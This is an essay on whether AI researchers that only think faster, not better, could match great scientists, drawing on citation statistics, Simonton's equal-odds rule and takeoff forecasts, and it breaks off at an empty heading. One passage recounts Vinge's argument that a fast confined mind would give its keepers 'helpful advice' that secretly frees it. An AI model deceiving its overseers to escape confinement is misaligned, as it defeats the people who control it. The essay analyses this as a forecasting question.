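# Whether Faster Thinking Substitutes for Better Thinking in Automated Research

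## The question and the terms it needs

Automated research means AI systems doing the work of scientists and engineers, such as choosing questions, designing and running experiments, proving theorems, and judging what the results mean. AI companies want it partly because a system that does good AI research can help build its successor. Forecasters usually assume that these systems will work many times faster than people. It is a separate and much less settled question how much the systems could achieve through speed alone if they thought no better than the people they replace.

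If an AI researcher has the same ability, knowledge and judgement about what to try next as a middling human researcher, but runs 50 times faster, it does 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. Would it produce what the human would have produced in 50 years? If so, would that work include the kind of thing that only a great scientist does, and does in five years?

The figure of 50 comes from *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research about the point at which AI does all of an AI company's research. The estimate multiplies factors of 3 for working all hours without tiring, 5 for raw speed, 2 for better coordination and 2 for using computation flexibly, then rounds the resulting 60 down to 50. The essay imagines 20,000 AI researchers running at once, each about as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher. The middling case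 removes both the high ability and the large numbers to isolate the effect of speed.

Even speed, the easier half of the comparison, does not convert exactly into years of work. Someone who works for 50 years has access to 50 years of other people's new papers and instruments, while a researcher who thinks 50 times faster for one year gets only one year's worth of both. The faster researcher also waits longer relative to its thinking speed. A 12-hour experiment that takes up a human's night is equivalent to 25 days for a mind running 50 times faster.

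### Speed, copies and quality

A laboratory that wants more research thinking can make each researcher think faster, run more researchers in parallel, or raise the quality of thinking, meaning what a researcher achieves per attempt or per hour of thought. Speed-only acceleration makes each researcher think faster without changing the number of researchers or the quality of their thinking, so more thinking fits into a calendar year.

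The definition lets the fast machine learn whatever a person would learn over 50 years, but it rules out redesigning or retraining the machine into a better thinker. Two examples from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) show that this border is blurry. According to the paper, fast AIs could work on a single problem for thousands of consecutive human lifetimes, and could spend the equivalent of a million years learning a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. The first example is purely a matter of speed. In the second, speed also leads to better thinking, because a million years of study would be expected to make the machine better at mathematics.

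In practice, nobody would choose to gain only speed. Redwood Research guesses in an essay that each tenfold gain in "effective compute", which measures better algorithms by the extra scale needed to match them, would give a company 3 times as many AI copies, 1.25 times the speed, and a twentyfold climb in rank among human professionals, such as from 2,000th best to 100th. Most of that gain comes from copies and quality, so the speed-only case is an abstraction. It is useful for asking how much of the forecast progress would remain if quality did not improve.

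### Vinge's dog and Bostrom's three forms

The best-known statement of the doubt that faster thinking can substitute for better thinking comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. His essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) helped to spread the idea of a "singularity", a point after which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. In it, he asked the reader to imagine a dog's mind sped up enormously: "Would a thousand years of doggy living add up to any human insight?"

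Vinge made the remark while arguing against the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal to confine superhuman machines and use their results safely. He thought confinement was hopeless because of the machines' speed. He argued that a person locked in a house by keepers who think a million times more slowly would, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. Vinge called such a fast thinker weakly superhuman. By strong superhumanity he meant more than a human-level mind running faster, and he used the dog to illustrate the difference. On his account, speed alone could free a confined human-level mind but could not give a dog human thoughts.

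The symposium text of Vinge's essay adds in brackets that a dog mind "cleverly rewired" and then run fast might give a different result. A slightly changed version, *Technological Singularity* (1993), omits this remark. Near the end of the essay, in discussing immortality, Vinge argues that after a few thousand years a mind of fixed capacity would look more like a repeating tape loop than a person. He offers no evidence for the number. If the limit is 3,000 years of thought, a researcher thinking 50 times faster would reach it after 60 calendar years, so it would hardly affect the opening case, but a mind running a million times faster would reach it in about a day.

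Vinge's dog analogy is doubtful evidence about scientists. Middling and great researchers both use language, keep notes and read what others found out, and a dog does none of this. The analogy applies only if the gap between the two researchers is like the gap between species, with some thoughts out of reach for one of them, and Vinge gives no argument that it is.

In *Genius dogs*, a half-joking post to a mailing list, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1997) argued that sped-up dogs could be a superintelligence. He started from the Turing machine, an idealised computer that can carry out any program by following simple rules for reading and writing symbols. A person with enough paper and patience can do the same by hand. Whatever a superintelligence does is presumably some program too, so a person who followed the right program fast enough could be a superintelligence, and so could dogs trained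 in the basic operations. Bostrom proposed training 20 poodles, copying them into a very fast computer, and taking the majority's answer as the output. Any dog that disagreed would get a virtual electric shock.

This seems logically right, and it shows that speed can in principle substitute for quality. But the poodles understand nothing, so all the insight is in their instructions. A researcher facing an unsolved problem lacks those instructions, and the post doesn't explain how the poodles would get them. A human, unlike a poodle, could at least look for better methods, and Bostrom guessed that a general algorithm for intelligence might be short enough to memorise.

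A year later, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) used "weak superintelligence" for a mind that can do roughly what a human brain can, only at a far higher speed. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* replaced the weak/strong distinction with three forms, summarised in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5*. A speed superintelligence does what a human does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and does best on tasks that divide into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it as at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, so it need not be faster than a human.

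Bostrom illustrates speed by how much work a fast mind could finish. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes a passage from Bostrom's book in which a brain emulation running at 10,000 times human speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times human speed does a millennium of intellectual work in a working day. We can accept this arithmetic without knowing what a single unchanging mind would produce in a millennium.

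The book also distinguishes direct from indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually build the others. For AI research, this is the serious reply to Vinge. A fast but middling AI researcher does not have to think like a great scientist if it can use its extra years to build something that does. Whether it can depends on whether building such a system itself requires a great scientist, which is the original question.

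Speed and copies are easy to confuse because 50 researchers working for a year and one researcher working 50 times faster both supply 50 researcher-years. They differ in serial time, the time in which each step can build on the last. In the reading guide's example, a person running at ten times the speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately do only a bit better than one. Groups also lose time to communication. The guide concludes that a comparable fast mind can do anything a group can, at least as well. It gives one possible exception, the variety of knowledge in a group, but partly discounts it because a fast mind could try different approaches at different times. That seems too quick for the speed-only case, since a single middling researcher may not have 50 different approaches to try.

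### Why economic models pass over the difference

Many models of AI progress treat all research effort as one substance. The benchmark, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, makes the rate of technological progress depend on the current level of technology $A$ and on research output $R$:

$$\dot{A} = \delta R^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\delta$ is a constant, $\lambda$ (at most 1) discounts duplicated parallel effort, and a positive $\beta$ means ideas get harder to find. Since $R$ is a single number, who supplies the research effort makes no difference. If a great researcher contributes a thousand units and a weak one contributes one, a thousand weak researchers contribute as much as the great one.

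Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli calls that implausible and divides AI progress into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of research a unit of computing power yields on those tasks. Getting more speed or more copies from the same computing power counts as efficiency, and no amount of speed lets AI do a task outside its capability. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also models lower running costs and greater capability as separate cases.

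Separating efficiency from the ability to do new tasks is an improvement, but Tadepalli's model assumes, without testing, that no amount of efficiency opens up a new task. It is also unclear which of the two categories AI's own strengths fall into. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) leaves open whether current models can get beyond existing concepts or whether their "super-humanness results solely from superhuman speed and memory".

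### Three measures of success

Part of the disagreement comes from people having different kinds of success in mind. Three measures keep them apart:

- the number of results above a fixed bar of importance, or "hits"
- the size of the best result
- whether a given problem gets solved at all

Speed is most likely to substitute for better thinking when the measure is the number of hits. A researcher who produces one hit every ten years would produce five in 50 years, provided that the hit rate, the share of works that are hits, stays constant as output grows. The equal-odds rule is roughly the claim that the hit rate does stay constant. Counting papers instead of hits would make speed look even better. In *Where is the acceleration of science?*, Brand (2026) found that output per author on the preprint server arXiv had risen since November 2022, but the papers did not seem to contain more results,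 judging by their figures, tables and theorems.

Speed helps less with the size of the best result. Fifty years of work will normally contain a better best paper than five years of the same person's work, but the gain may be small, and it has to make up for any lasting difference in ability between researchers. Some researchers estimate this difference with the Q parameter, a number that multiplies the impact of everything a scientist publishes, so a great scientist's ordinary paper might have more impact than a middling scientist's best.

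The outcome on a given problem depends on the researcher's chance of solving it in any year of work. Suppose the middling researcher has a 1% chance each year, independent of previous years. Over 50 years the chance of success is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 40%. If the yearly chance is zero, the researcher will not succeed even in a million years. It is hard to distinguish these two cases from human careers, because someone with a 1% yearly chance would still fail two times in three over a 40-year career. A record of failure by ordinary scientists is therefore weak evidence that speed would not help them.

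Different measures also matter for different research problems. Many small savings in the cost of training a model add up, so the number of hits is the measure that matters there. When progress depends on one missing idea, many smaller results may be worth very little.

### Citations and heavy tails

Nobody can run a scientist at 50 times normal speed, so the nearest evidence is statistical. It comes from scientometrics, which studies science through records of who published what, when and with whom, and who cited it. These records cover very large numbers of careers and show how output, age, luck and lasting differences between people correlate with important work.

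Researchers usually measure a paper's importance by its citations, the references that later papers make to it. Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so a raw total would favour a paper from 1960 over one from 1990. Researchers often count only the citations from the first ten years after publication, which gives both papers equal time and is long enough for slow starters to find readers. But no paper published after 2016 has a complete ten-year count yet, which excludes most of the work behind today's AI. Citations also measure how much other researchers used a work, which is related to its importance but not the same thing. A useful method can collect more citations than a deep theorem, and citation habits differ between fields and decades.

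Citation counts have a heavy-tailed distribution, which means that rare values are very large compared with typical ones. Most papers get a handful of citations and a few get tens of thousands, so one paper can have more citations than the rest of a researcher's work combined. Human height is not heavy-tailed, since the tallest person in a crowd is rarely even 50% taller than average. In a simple version of a heavy-tailed distribution, the share of papers with more than $x$ citations falls in proportion to $x^{-\alpha}$. With $\alpha = 2$, doubling $x$ leaves a quarter as many papers above it, and raising it tenfold leaves a hundredth.

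A heavy tail does not by itself show why the largest values are so large. A commenter on the *Superintelligence 5* guide argued that limited attention and people's tendency to cite already-cited work could produce nearly all of the pattern, regardless of merit. Redwood Research's essay, by contrast, says of its own field that the best scientist at an AI company seems to get far more out of the same computing power than the median one. If luck produces the tail, making more attempts is a reasonable way to reach it, but if lasting ability does, a fast researcher of middling ability would still be drawing those attempts from a worse distribution than the best researchers do.

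### Takeoff

The question matters in practice because the answer could affect the pace of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level at research to far beyond it. In his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005), Vinge called a takeoff soft if it takes years and hard if it takes a very short time. Forecasters often express the pace as a progress multiplier, which is how many times faster AI research advances with AI help than without it. At a multiplier of 5, research advances as far in one week with AI as it would in five weeks without it.

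In *Takeoff Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) estimate that the quality of AI researchers' thinking could greatly affect the pace of progress. Their "superhuman AI researcher" does the job of the best human AI researcher 30 times faster, and there are 30 times as many copies of it as the company has human researchers. They estimate that it multiplies the pace of progress by 25. Their next milestone, a "superintelligent AI researcher", has the same minimum speed and number of copies but is vastly better at the work, and its multiplier is 250. They say that the forecast rests heavily on intuitive judgement. By their estimates, better thinking makes progress ten times faster than it would be with AI researchers that only match the best human in quality and work 30 times faster.

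## The case that more attempts bring more breakthroughs

If breakthroughs depend largely on luck, a researcher who makes 50 times as many attempts should have far more of them without being any cleverer. In *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity* (2022), the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton reviews the theory behind this view, which he has defended since the 1980s. The theory goes back to a 1960 article in which the psychologist Donald Campbell argued that people think creatively by coming up with many ideas, testing them, and keeping the few that work. Simonton finds the same idea in the philosopher Alexander Bain, who wrote in 1855 that discovery depends so much on chance that people can only hope "to multiply the chances by multiplying the experiments".

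### Trial and selection

In this theory, an idea is "blind" to the extent that the person who has it does not know beforehand whether it will work. A blind search can still be systematic. A radar beam sweeps the sky in a fixed order, but it is blind because it gives every direction equal time wherever the aircraft are. Simonton's slides for *Creativity and Discovery as Blind Variation (and Selective Retention)* (2015) give this example and a scientific one, the computer program BACON. It rediscovered Kepler's third law by trying one combination of a planet's orbital period and distance after another, until it found that the square of the period divided by the cube of the distance is the same for every planet. BACON needed no insight into astronomy, but its programmers had already chosen the two quantities and the kind of formula to look for, which is a good part of the discovery.

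Speed can fully make up for missing knowledge when the list of options is short and one of them has to work. James Watson had four possible ways to pair the bases inside the DNA double helix and knew that one was right, so he tried them out with models. Simonton notes that Watson did not use Chargaff's rules, the finding that certain bases occur in matching amounts, which would have pointed him towards the answer. But the rules would have saved him at most three tries, which a fast researcher could make in little time. Most research has no guaranteed answer and is more like Simonton's example of digging for fossils at a site where nobody knows whether there are any. A faster digger finishes sooner, but somebody still has to choose where to dig.

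Great scientists have often described their own work as mostly failure. In passages that Simonton quotes in his slides, Michael Faraday wrote that even in the most successful cases, less than a tenth of an investigator's hopes and suggestions came true, and Hermann von Helmholtz compared himself to a climber who keeps retracing his steps and discovers at the summit that he could have taken an easy road from the start. Helmholtz admitted that his papers described only the easy road. So anyone who judges great scientists by their papers will probably overestimate how much they foresaw.

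This is good evidence that great scientists need many attempts, but it doesn't show that everyone needs equally many. If one in ten of Faraday's ideas worked and one in a thousand of a middling chemist's did, both would fail most of the time, but Faraday would need only a hundredth as many attempts per success.

Simonton has a more formal argument that foresight fails exactly where breakthroughs happen. He scores the creativity of an idea as

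$$c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$$

where $p$ is the chance that the thinker comes up with it straight away, $u$ is how useful it turns out to be, and $v$ is how far the thinker knew that in advance. All three run from 0 to 1. An original idea ($p = 0.1$) that works well ($u = 0.9$) and began as an informed hunch ($v = 0.5$) scores only about 0.4. Simonton generated 10,000 imaginary ideas with random values for the three quantities and compared their creativity with their "sightedness", $puv$. As Simonton, in *Abstracts 400-599*, summarises the result, creative ideas were very rare, and none of them was highly sighted. If that is how research works, expertise runs out at the frontier and the great researcher has to guess there like everybody else. The one who can make the most guesses then has the advantage.

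However, much of this conclusion follows from how the formula defines creativity. An engineer who correctly foresees that a new way of training AI will work has $v = 1$, so the idea scores zero for creativity however useful it is. Foreseeing its success doesn't make it less valuable to an AI company. Simonton accepts that a critic can reject the theory by rejecting his definition of creativity. He also says blind search matters more in the arts than in the physical sciences, where expertise plays a larger role. AI research has measurable goals but relies heavily on trial and error, so it doesn't fit neatly with either.

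### The equal-odds rule

Campbell's theory was about ideas in a person's head, which nobody can count. In 1985 Simonton applied it to finished works, which anyone can count, and arrived at what he later called the equal-odds rule:

$$H_i = \rho\,T_i + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of works, $H_i$ the number of hits among them, $\rho$ the hit rate, and $\varepsilon_i$ a random error that averages zero. In the within-career version, each $i$ is a period in one person's life. Under the rule, the person's productive periods contain more hits only because they contain more works. In the between-career version, each $i$ is a different person, and prolific people have more hits for the same reason.

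If a middling researcher writes two papers a year and 5% of them are hits, the ten papers from five years should contain half a hit on average, and the 100 papers from 50 years should contain five. The actual number over 50 years would usually be between three and seven, and the chance of no hits at all is under 1%. A copy of this researcher that worked 50 times faster, but no better, would write 100 papers in one year. A great researcher who also wrote two papers a year, with a hit rate of 25%, could expect two or three hits in five years.

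Under the equal-odds rule, a researcher who is 50 times faster produces hits as quickly as one whose hit rate is 50 times higher. Which researcher does better depends on how high the bar for a hit is. Suppose we raise it until only one in 2,000 of the middling researcher's papers clears it, against one in 100 of the great researcher's. The fast middling researcher then waits 20 calendar years on average for a hit, and the great one 50, so speed still wins, but by a smaller margin. If the gap between their hit rates keeps widening as the bar rises, the great researcher eventually comes out ahead. The equal-odds rule allows this because it describes only how hits grow with output at a given bar, not how people compare at different bars.

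Simonton no longer thinks the rule follows from the theory. Authors choose which papers to publish, and a paper usually contains many ideas of uneven quality, so it is a poor stand-in for a single blind guess. In his 2022 review, he says he had no real justification for extending the theory from ideas to finished works. He still thinks more output should bring more hits, but he is much less sure that the hit rate should stay constant, and he mentions diminishing returns as an alternative. The rule therefore depends on the career data, and later, stricter tests have had mixed results.

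### The historical data

The original evidence that people produce more major work during the more productive periods of their careers came from small groups of famous people. In a 1977 study, summarized in his *Abstracts 1-199*, Simonton split the lives of 10 classical composers into five-year periods and counted the major and minor compositions in each. He did the same for individual musical themes. By both counts, the periods with more output also had more major work.

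In 1985, Simonton studied 10 psychologists who had won an award for distinguished scientific contributions, measuring the quality of their publications by citations. He compared four models of how the share of major work changes over a career, including one based on growing expertise and one based on youthful enthusiasm. A constant chance of success fitted best. *Age and the Entrepreneur*, a blog post that quotes his 1988 review at length, reports that major and minor works follow nearly the same curve over a person's life and still rise and fall together within it. The proportion of major works fluctuates without any trend. *Age and the Entrepreneur* concludes that people should make more attempts instead of trying to raise their success rate, arguing that if Beethoven couldn't raise his, others shouldn't expect to raise theirs.

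Individual careers show the same pattern. Kaufman and Gregoire, in *Why Creativity Is a Numbers Game*, report popularity scores that Simonton calculated for Shakespeare's plays. *Hamlet* scores 100%, while *Troilus and Cressida*, written soon afterwards, scores 23%. *Macbeth* scores 83%, and *Timon of Athens*, from a little later, scores 3%. Thomas Edison held 1,093 patents, most of which were unsuccessful. If Shakespeare and Edison could reliably have recognised a hit in advance, they probably wouldn't have spent time on so many failures, although they may also have needed the money.

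Comparisons between careers have larger samples and show very large differences in output. The top tenth of contributors in a field typically produce about half of all its work, the bottom half produce 15%, and the most prolific person produces about 100 times as much as the least prolific. Hambrick (1998), summarising a 1997 paper by Simonton, gives the correlation between total output and hits as 0.5 to 0.7, so output accounts for between a quarter and a half of the variation in hits. Luck and real differences in hit rate could both contribute to the rest. Hambrick mentions "perfectionists" as a possible exception to the rule, with Gregor Mendel, who published eight papers, as the likely example.

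Another kind of evidence comes from discoveries that several people made independently. Simonton examined 579 of these, along with 789 scientists and inventors, and found that chance explained them best, followed by the spirit of the times and then genius. The number of people who make the same discovery closely follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that independent chance events produce. In 1986, Simonton used that pattern to estimate that over a third of possible discoveries were never made.

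If correct, that estimate would strongly support the case for speed. In the simplest Poisson model, a discovery that people make once on average has a 37% chance of being missed, and doubling the number of attempts cuts this to 14%. But nobody can count discoveries that never happened. Simonton's own simulations from the same year show that several chance models fit the observed discoveries equally well while giving different estimates of how many go unmade.

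Simonton also reported in his 1988 review that above an IQ of about 120, with some variation between fields, intelligence does little to predict who will be more creative. This only weakly supports the view that a competent researcher mainly needs more attempts, because IQ tests don't measure research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments to pursue.

### Why the within-career version matters for speed

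Only the within-career version directly supports speed-only acceleration, because it concerns what happens when the same mind produces more. Suppose that talented people have more hits and also write more papers, because they enjoy the work or attract better students. Prolific people would then have more hits, as in the between-career version, but making a middling researcher write ten times as many papers might produce no more hits.

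The case for speed requires only that each person's hit rate hold steady as their output grows. A 50-fold increase in output then brings a 50-fold increase in hits, even if people differ a great deal in their hit rates. A strict form of the between-career version also assumes that everyone has the same hit rate. If that were true, great scientists would be great only because they produced more, and speed would completely substitute for quality in determining the number of hits.

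The lack of a trend in hit rate over a career is also more useful here than the link between busy periods and hits. A fast AI researcher fits more years of its own time into each calendar year and works at an ordinary pace in each, so it resembles a person with a longer career rather than a busier one. If works from a person's fourth decade are as likely to be hits as works from the first, then papers from an extra decade should be about as likely to be hits too. People tend to produce less in later life, for reasons that may or may not apply to a machine.

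The within-career data have two serious weaknesses as a guide to automated research. They come from people chosen for their success, whereas the fast researcher considered here is middling. And nobody's output varies 50-fold from one period of life to another. Differences that large exist only between people, who also differ in talent, funding and reputation. A machine running 50 times faster than a human gets through about one long human career in its first calendar year, so the data have some bearing on that year but very little on the tenth.

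### Three imaginary companies

*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland, 2025) reaches a conclusion that favors speed without using career data. It uses an intuition pump, a thought experiment meant to bring out what people already believe. Ryan Greenblatt, the main author, asks the reader to compare three AI companies with the same total computing power, measured in years of use of the H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

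| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at a leading AI company | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

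NormalCorp represents a leading AI company in the near future, and AutomatedCorp represents the same company after AI has taken over its research. AutomatedCorp has 200,000 AI researchers who think 50 times faster than people. Each does 50 years of work in a calendar year, and chips seem correspondingly scarce and slow to them.

SlowCorp tests intuitions in the other direction. Most people would expect a company with one week, 800 staff and no outstanding researchers to achieve far less than NormalCorp does in a year. Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's total progress on algorithms in at most a tenth of its year. The step up from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is at least as large as the one from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, so it should also speed up progress at least tenfold, and his best guess is about twentyfold. Anyone who thinks that SlowCorp would be much slower than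 NormalCorp, but that AutomatedCorp would be only slightly faster, has to explain why extra labour happens to stop being useful at the level of human researchers.

Greenblatt supports the symmetry with a thought experiment about an alien civilisation that has computers similar to ours, but whose AI researchers are 50 times slower than ours and no better than our median. The aliens could draw up the same table, and their AutomatedCorp would look much like our NormalCorp. They would be wrong to conclude that faster and better researchers wouldn't help. Greenblatt argues that unless we have direct evidence about where the limits are, we should assume that we could be in the aliens' position.

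This is a good reply to the assumption that present-day research speed is a natural maximum, but it is a much weaker basis for the number 20, which still comes from intuition. The guess is also far more modest than it looks. AutomatedCorp has 10 million researcher-years and NormalCorp has 4,000, so if hits rose in proportion to researcher-years, AutomatedCorp would have 2,500 times as many. Greenblatt expects 20 times the progress, so his estimate already allows for heavy losses from duplicated work and from sharing the same computing power.

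### Where the symmetry might fail

Greenblatt and Lifland list several ways in which going up might differ from going down:

- Extra staff get in each other's way more as their numbers grow. To allow for this, SlowCorp has only 5 times fewer staff than NormalCorp, while AutomatedCorp has 50 times more. Under the penalties they assume, both changes are worth roughly a factor of 3.
- A week is an awkwardly short time for people, who need to settle into a task. Greenblatt expects the cut from a year to a week to hurt more than the same cut from 50 years to a year.
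- The best researchers matter more than the median ones. SlowCorp loses its best people, whereas AutomatedCorp mainly raises everyone else to their level.
- Companies may already balance spending on staff and chips. A farm with 100 times less water grows far less wheat, but one with 100 times more water does not grow 100 times as much.

Greenblatt is sceptical of the wheat argument because extra computing power has remained useful even though the amount behind AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012. He adds that AI companies can't simply pay for faster researchers or much better ones, so there is little reason to think they have bought the ideal amount of either.

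A commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* raised a sharper objection, that SlowCorp would do badly partly because it has few resources and partly because its methods were developed for different conditions. It would have 625,000 chips for each researcher, which today's methods aren't designed for, and only a week to work, which is less time than a normal large training run takes. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its experiments and learned to finish training runs in a day. Only the shortage of resources has a counterpart in AutomatedCorp, because AutomatedCorp has decades of thinking time in which to adapt its methods. The commenter concluded that a fair comparison needs a SlowCorp that has always worked this way, and that nobody has useful intuitions about such a company.

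I think this objection succeeds against the tenfold figure, although it leaves the direction of the argument alone.

The slow aliens in Greenblatt's story would have adapted to their own pace, so the gap between their world and ours could be much smaller than the gap between an unprepared SlowCorp and NormalCorp.

Other commenters doubted that so many researchers would be worth having. One suggested that 1,000 research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over, and thought a tenfold speedup was more likely than a twentyfold one. The authors replied that even under a harsh penalty for parallel work, 50 times as many workers would be worth about as much as a fivefold increase in speed. AutomatedCorp's researchers are also 50 times faster, so on these figures their speed adds far more labour than their numbers do.

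Another commenter disagreed, tentatively expecting steeply diminishing returns to thinking longer about experiment design. They also thought that many researchers would find it hard to design experiments together, because they would have to pool their research taste, which comes mostly from experience of running experiments. Commenters in the thread also disputed whether computing power for experiments would limit AutomatedCorp.

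### Holding quality fixed

AutomatedCorp differs from NormalCorp in speed, numbers and quality all at once, so the guess of 20 is not an estimate of what speed alone would do. A rough calculation can separate them. Suppose that the pace of progress rises as a fixed power $a$ of effective research labour. AutomatedCorp gets a factor of 50 from speed, about 3.2 from its extra staff after Greenblatt's penalty, and an unknown factor $q$ from quality. His guess then implies

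$$(50 \times 3.2 \times q)^a = 20$$

and speed alone would multiply progress by $50^a$. If better researchers added nothing ($q = 1$), $a$ would be about 0.59 and speed alone would make progress 10 times faster. If their quality were worth as much as 10 times the labour, speed alone would give a factor of about 5, and if it were worth 100 times the labour, a factor of a little over 3. The more someone thinks quality matters, the less of the twentyfold speedup is left for speed.

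Even these figures overstate what fast but middling researchers could achieve, because they are based on speeding up NormalCorp's existing staff, which may include a fifth of the 1,000 best people in the field. A company of median researchers running 50 times faster would lack those people, which Greenblatt counts among SlowCorp's handicaps. The calculation also assumes that enough ordinary labour can replace any amount of quality. If some advances need an idea that a median researcher would never have, changing $q$ can't account for the loss.

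This case may be closer to reality than AutomatedCorp. When a commenter doubted that AI systems could change how they frame a problem, the authors replied that any such difficulty should also affect human researchers, if the AI systems really are as good as the best humans. But they conceded that the first systems to fully automate research might be "less generally smart" and less flexible than people, and compensate with speed and vast knowledge.

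## The case that ability sets what any number of attempts can reach

Speed can make up for weaker thinking only if the extra work has a fair chance of being important. The best-known statistical evidence against it having that chance comes from Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*. They found lasting differences between scientists in how much impact their papers have, and concluded that writing more papers does little for a scientist whose papers usually have little impact.

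### Why luck and output are not enough

Sinatra and colleagues started with 236,884 physicists who published in the *Physical Review* journals between 1893 and 2010. They kept the 2,887 whose records spanned at least 20 years, with at least ten papers and at least one every five years. They measured a paper's impact by its citations after ten years, counting only those from the same family of journals, so their figures are lower than those in a general database. 5% of the physicists ever had a paper with 200 or more citations. The team also checked its findings on 24,630 researchers in biology, chemistry, cognitive science, ecology, economics and neuroscience.

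Their first model assumed that scientists differ only in how many papers they write, and that every paper draws its citations from the same distribution, regardless of author. This is the strict between-career version of the equal-odds rule. The model correctly reproduces the random-impact rule, which says that a scientist's most-cited paper is equally likely to fall anywhere in the sequence of their papers. But prolific physicists' most-cited papers had more citations than their larger output could explain. Physicists with a very highly cited paper also tended to have other well-cited papers, which the model does not predict.

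The second of these failures is less serious than it appeared. Simkin (2021), in *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact*, found that Sinatra and colleagues had miscalculated the lottery model's prediction. They had fixed the citations of the best paper and averaged the other papers, when they should have done the reverse. With the correct curve, the lottery model fits much more nearly as well as the model that allows for lasting differences between people, although the latter still fits better.

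*The Science of Science* (Wang and Barabási, 2021) describes a much larger study that also suggests output isn't enough. It covered more than 15 million scientists between 1996 and 2011. The fewer than 1% who published every year produced 41.7% of all papers, but 87.1% of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. If every paper had the same chance of passing 1,000 citations, the two percentages would be about equal. Large teams may exaggerate the difference, since a paper with many authors is more likely to include someone from this group and may also attract more citations.

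### Impact as luck times ability

To account for the differences between people, Sinatra and colleagues introduced the Q parameter, written $Q_i$ for scientist $i$:

$$c = Q_i\,p$$

Here $c$ is a paper's citations after ten years. In this model, a scientist picks a project whose potential $p$ is drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for all scientists, then makes more or less of it depending on $Q_i$. A highly cited paper usually needs both a high $Q_i$ and a high $p$, though a scientist with any $Q_i$ can write a paper that nobody cites.

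For a scientist with many papers, they estimated $Q$ as

$$Q_i = e^{\langle \log c \rangle_i - \mu_p}$$

where $\langle \log c \rangle_i$ is the average logarithm of the scientist's citation counts and $\mu_p$ is the average of $\log p$ across the whole field. Averaging logarithms means that one famous paper has little effect, so a high $Q$ requires consistently well-cited work. Three of the physicists had each written about 100 papers, but their $Q$ values were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49.

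Luck still accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between papers: on a logarithmic scale, the fitted variance is 0.93 for $p$ and 0.21 for $Q$. A middling scientist's paper will therefore beat a great scientist's quite often, and the difference between the two scientists becomes clear only over many papers.

The fit also suggests that $p$ is unrelated to $Q$, but the model can't separate a scientist's taste in choosing projects from their skill in carrying them out. If a scientist always chose projects with twice the potential, every paper would get twice the citations, and this would appear in the formula as a doubled $Q$. Wang and Barabási take the fit to mean that all scientists draw their ideas from the same pool and differ in what they do with them, which would make research taste surprisingly unimportant. It is safer to treat $Q$ as everything that consistently raises a person's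 impact per paper, including taste.

### Does Q change with experience?

A fast AI researcher would gain decades of experience in its first year, so it matters whether experience raises $Q$. Sinatra and colleagues compared the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least 50 papers each. For 95.1% of them, the difference in $Q$ was no larger than chance would produce. The team also tracked $Q$ over a moving window of 30 papers. It stayed within the expected range for about three-quarters of the physicists and varied slightly more for the rest.

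Luck affects each paper so much that one physicist could improve by half without the change being distinguishable from noise. But a general improvement would have shown up across the whole group, and Sinatra and colleagues found no systematic trend. If machines are like people in this respect, 50 years of practice would give a middling AI researcher many more papers but roughly the same $Q$. However, according to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), a constant $Q$ explains the differences between scientists but not all the changes within a career.

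### Nobel laureates

Sinatra and colleagues also tested whether $Q$ predicts Nobel Prizes, not just citations. They ranked the physicists by $Q$, by number of papers, by total citations, by citations to their best paper, and by h-index (the largest number $h$ for which a scientist has $h$ papers with at least $h$ citations each). Ranking by $Q$ was best at placing Nobel laureates near the top, and ranking by number of papers was worst.

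Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, accepted that $Q$ beat the other measures but argued that it still predicted poorly. From the published graphs, Simkin estimated that the sample contained 25 laureates and about 2,890 other physicists. The top 25 places in the $Q$ ranking included only 5 of the laureates, which gives a correlation of 0.19. The lowest-ranked laureate was in about 759th place.

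Five out of 25 is a better result than the low correlation suggests. A random group of 25 physicists from this sample would include a laureate only about one time in five. No more than three people can share the physics prize in any year, and many physicists who deserve it never win. The result is good evidence that $Q$ reflects something physicists value, but weaker evidence that it reflects ability, because reputation may also influence the people who choose the winners.

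### What more papers buy

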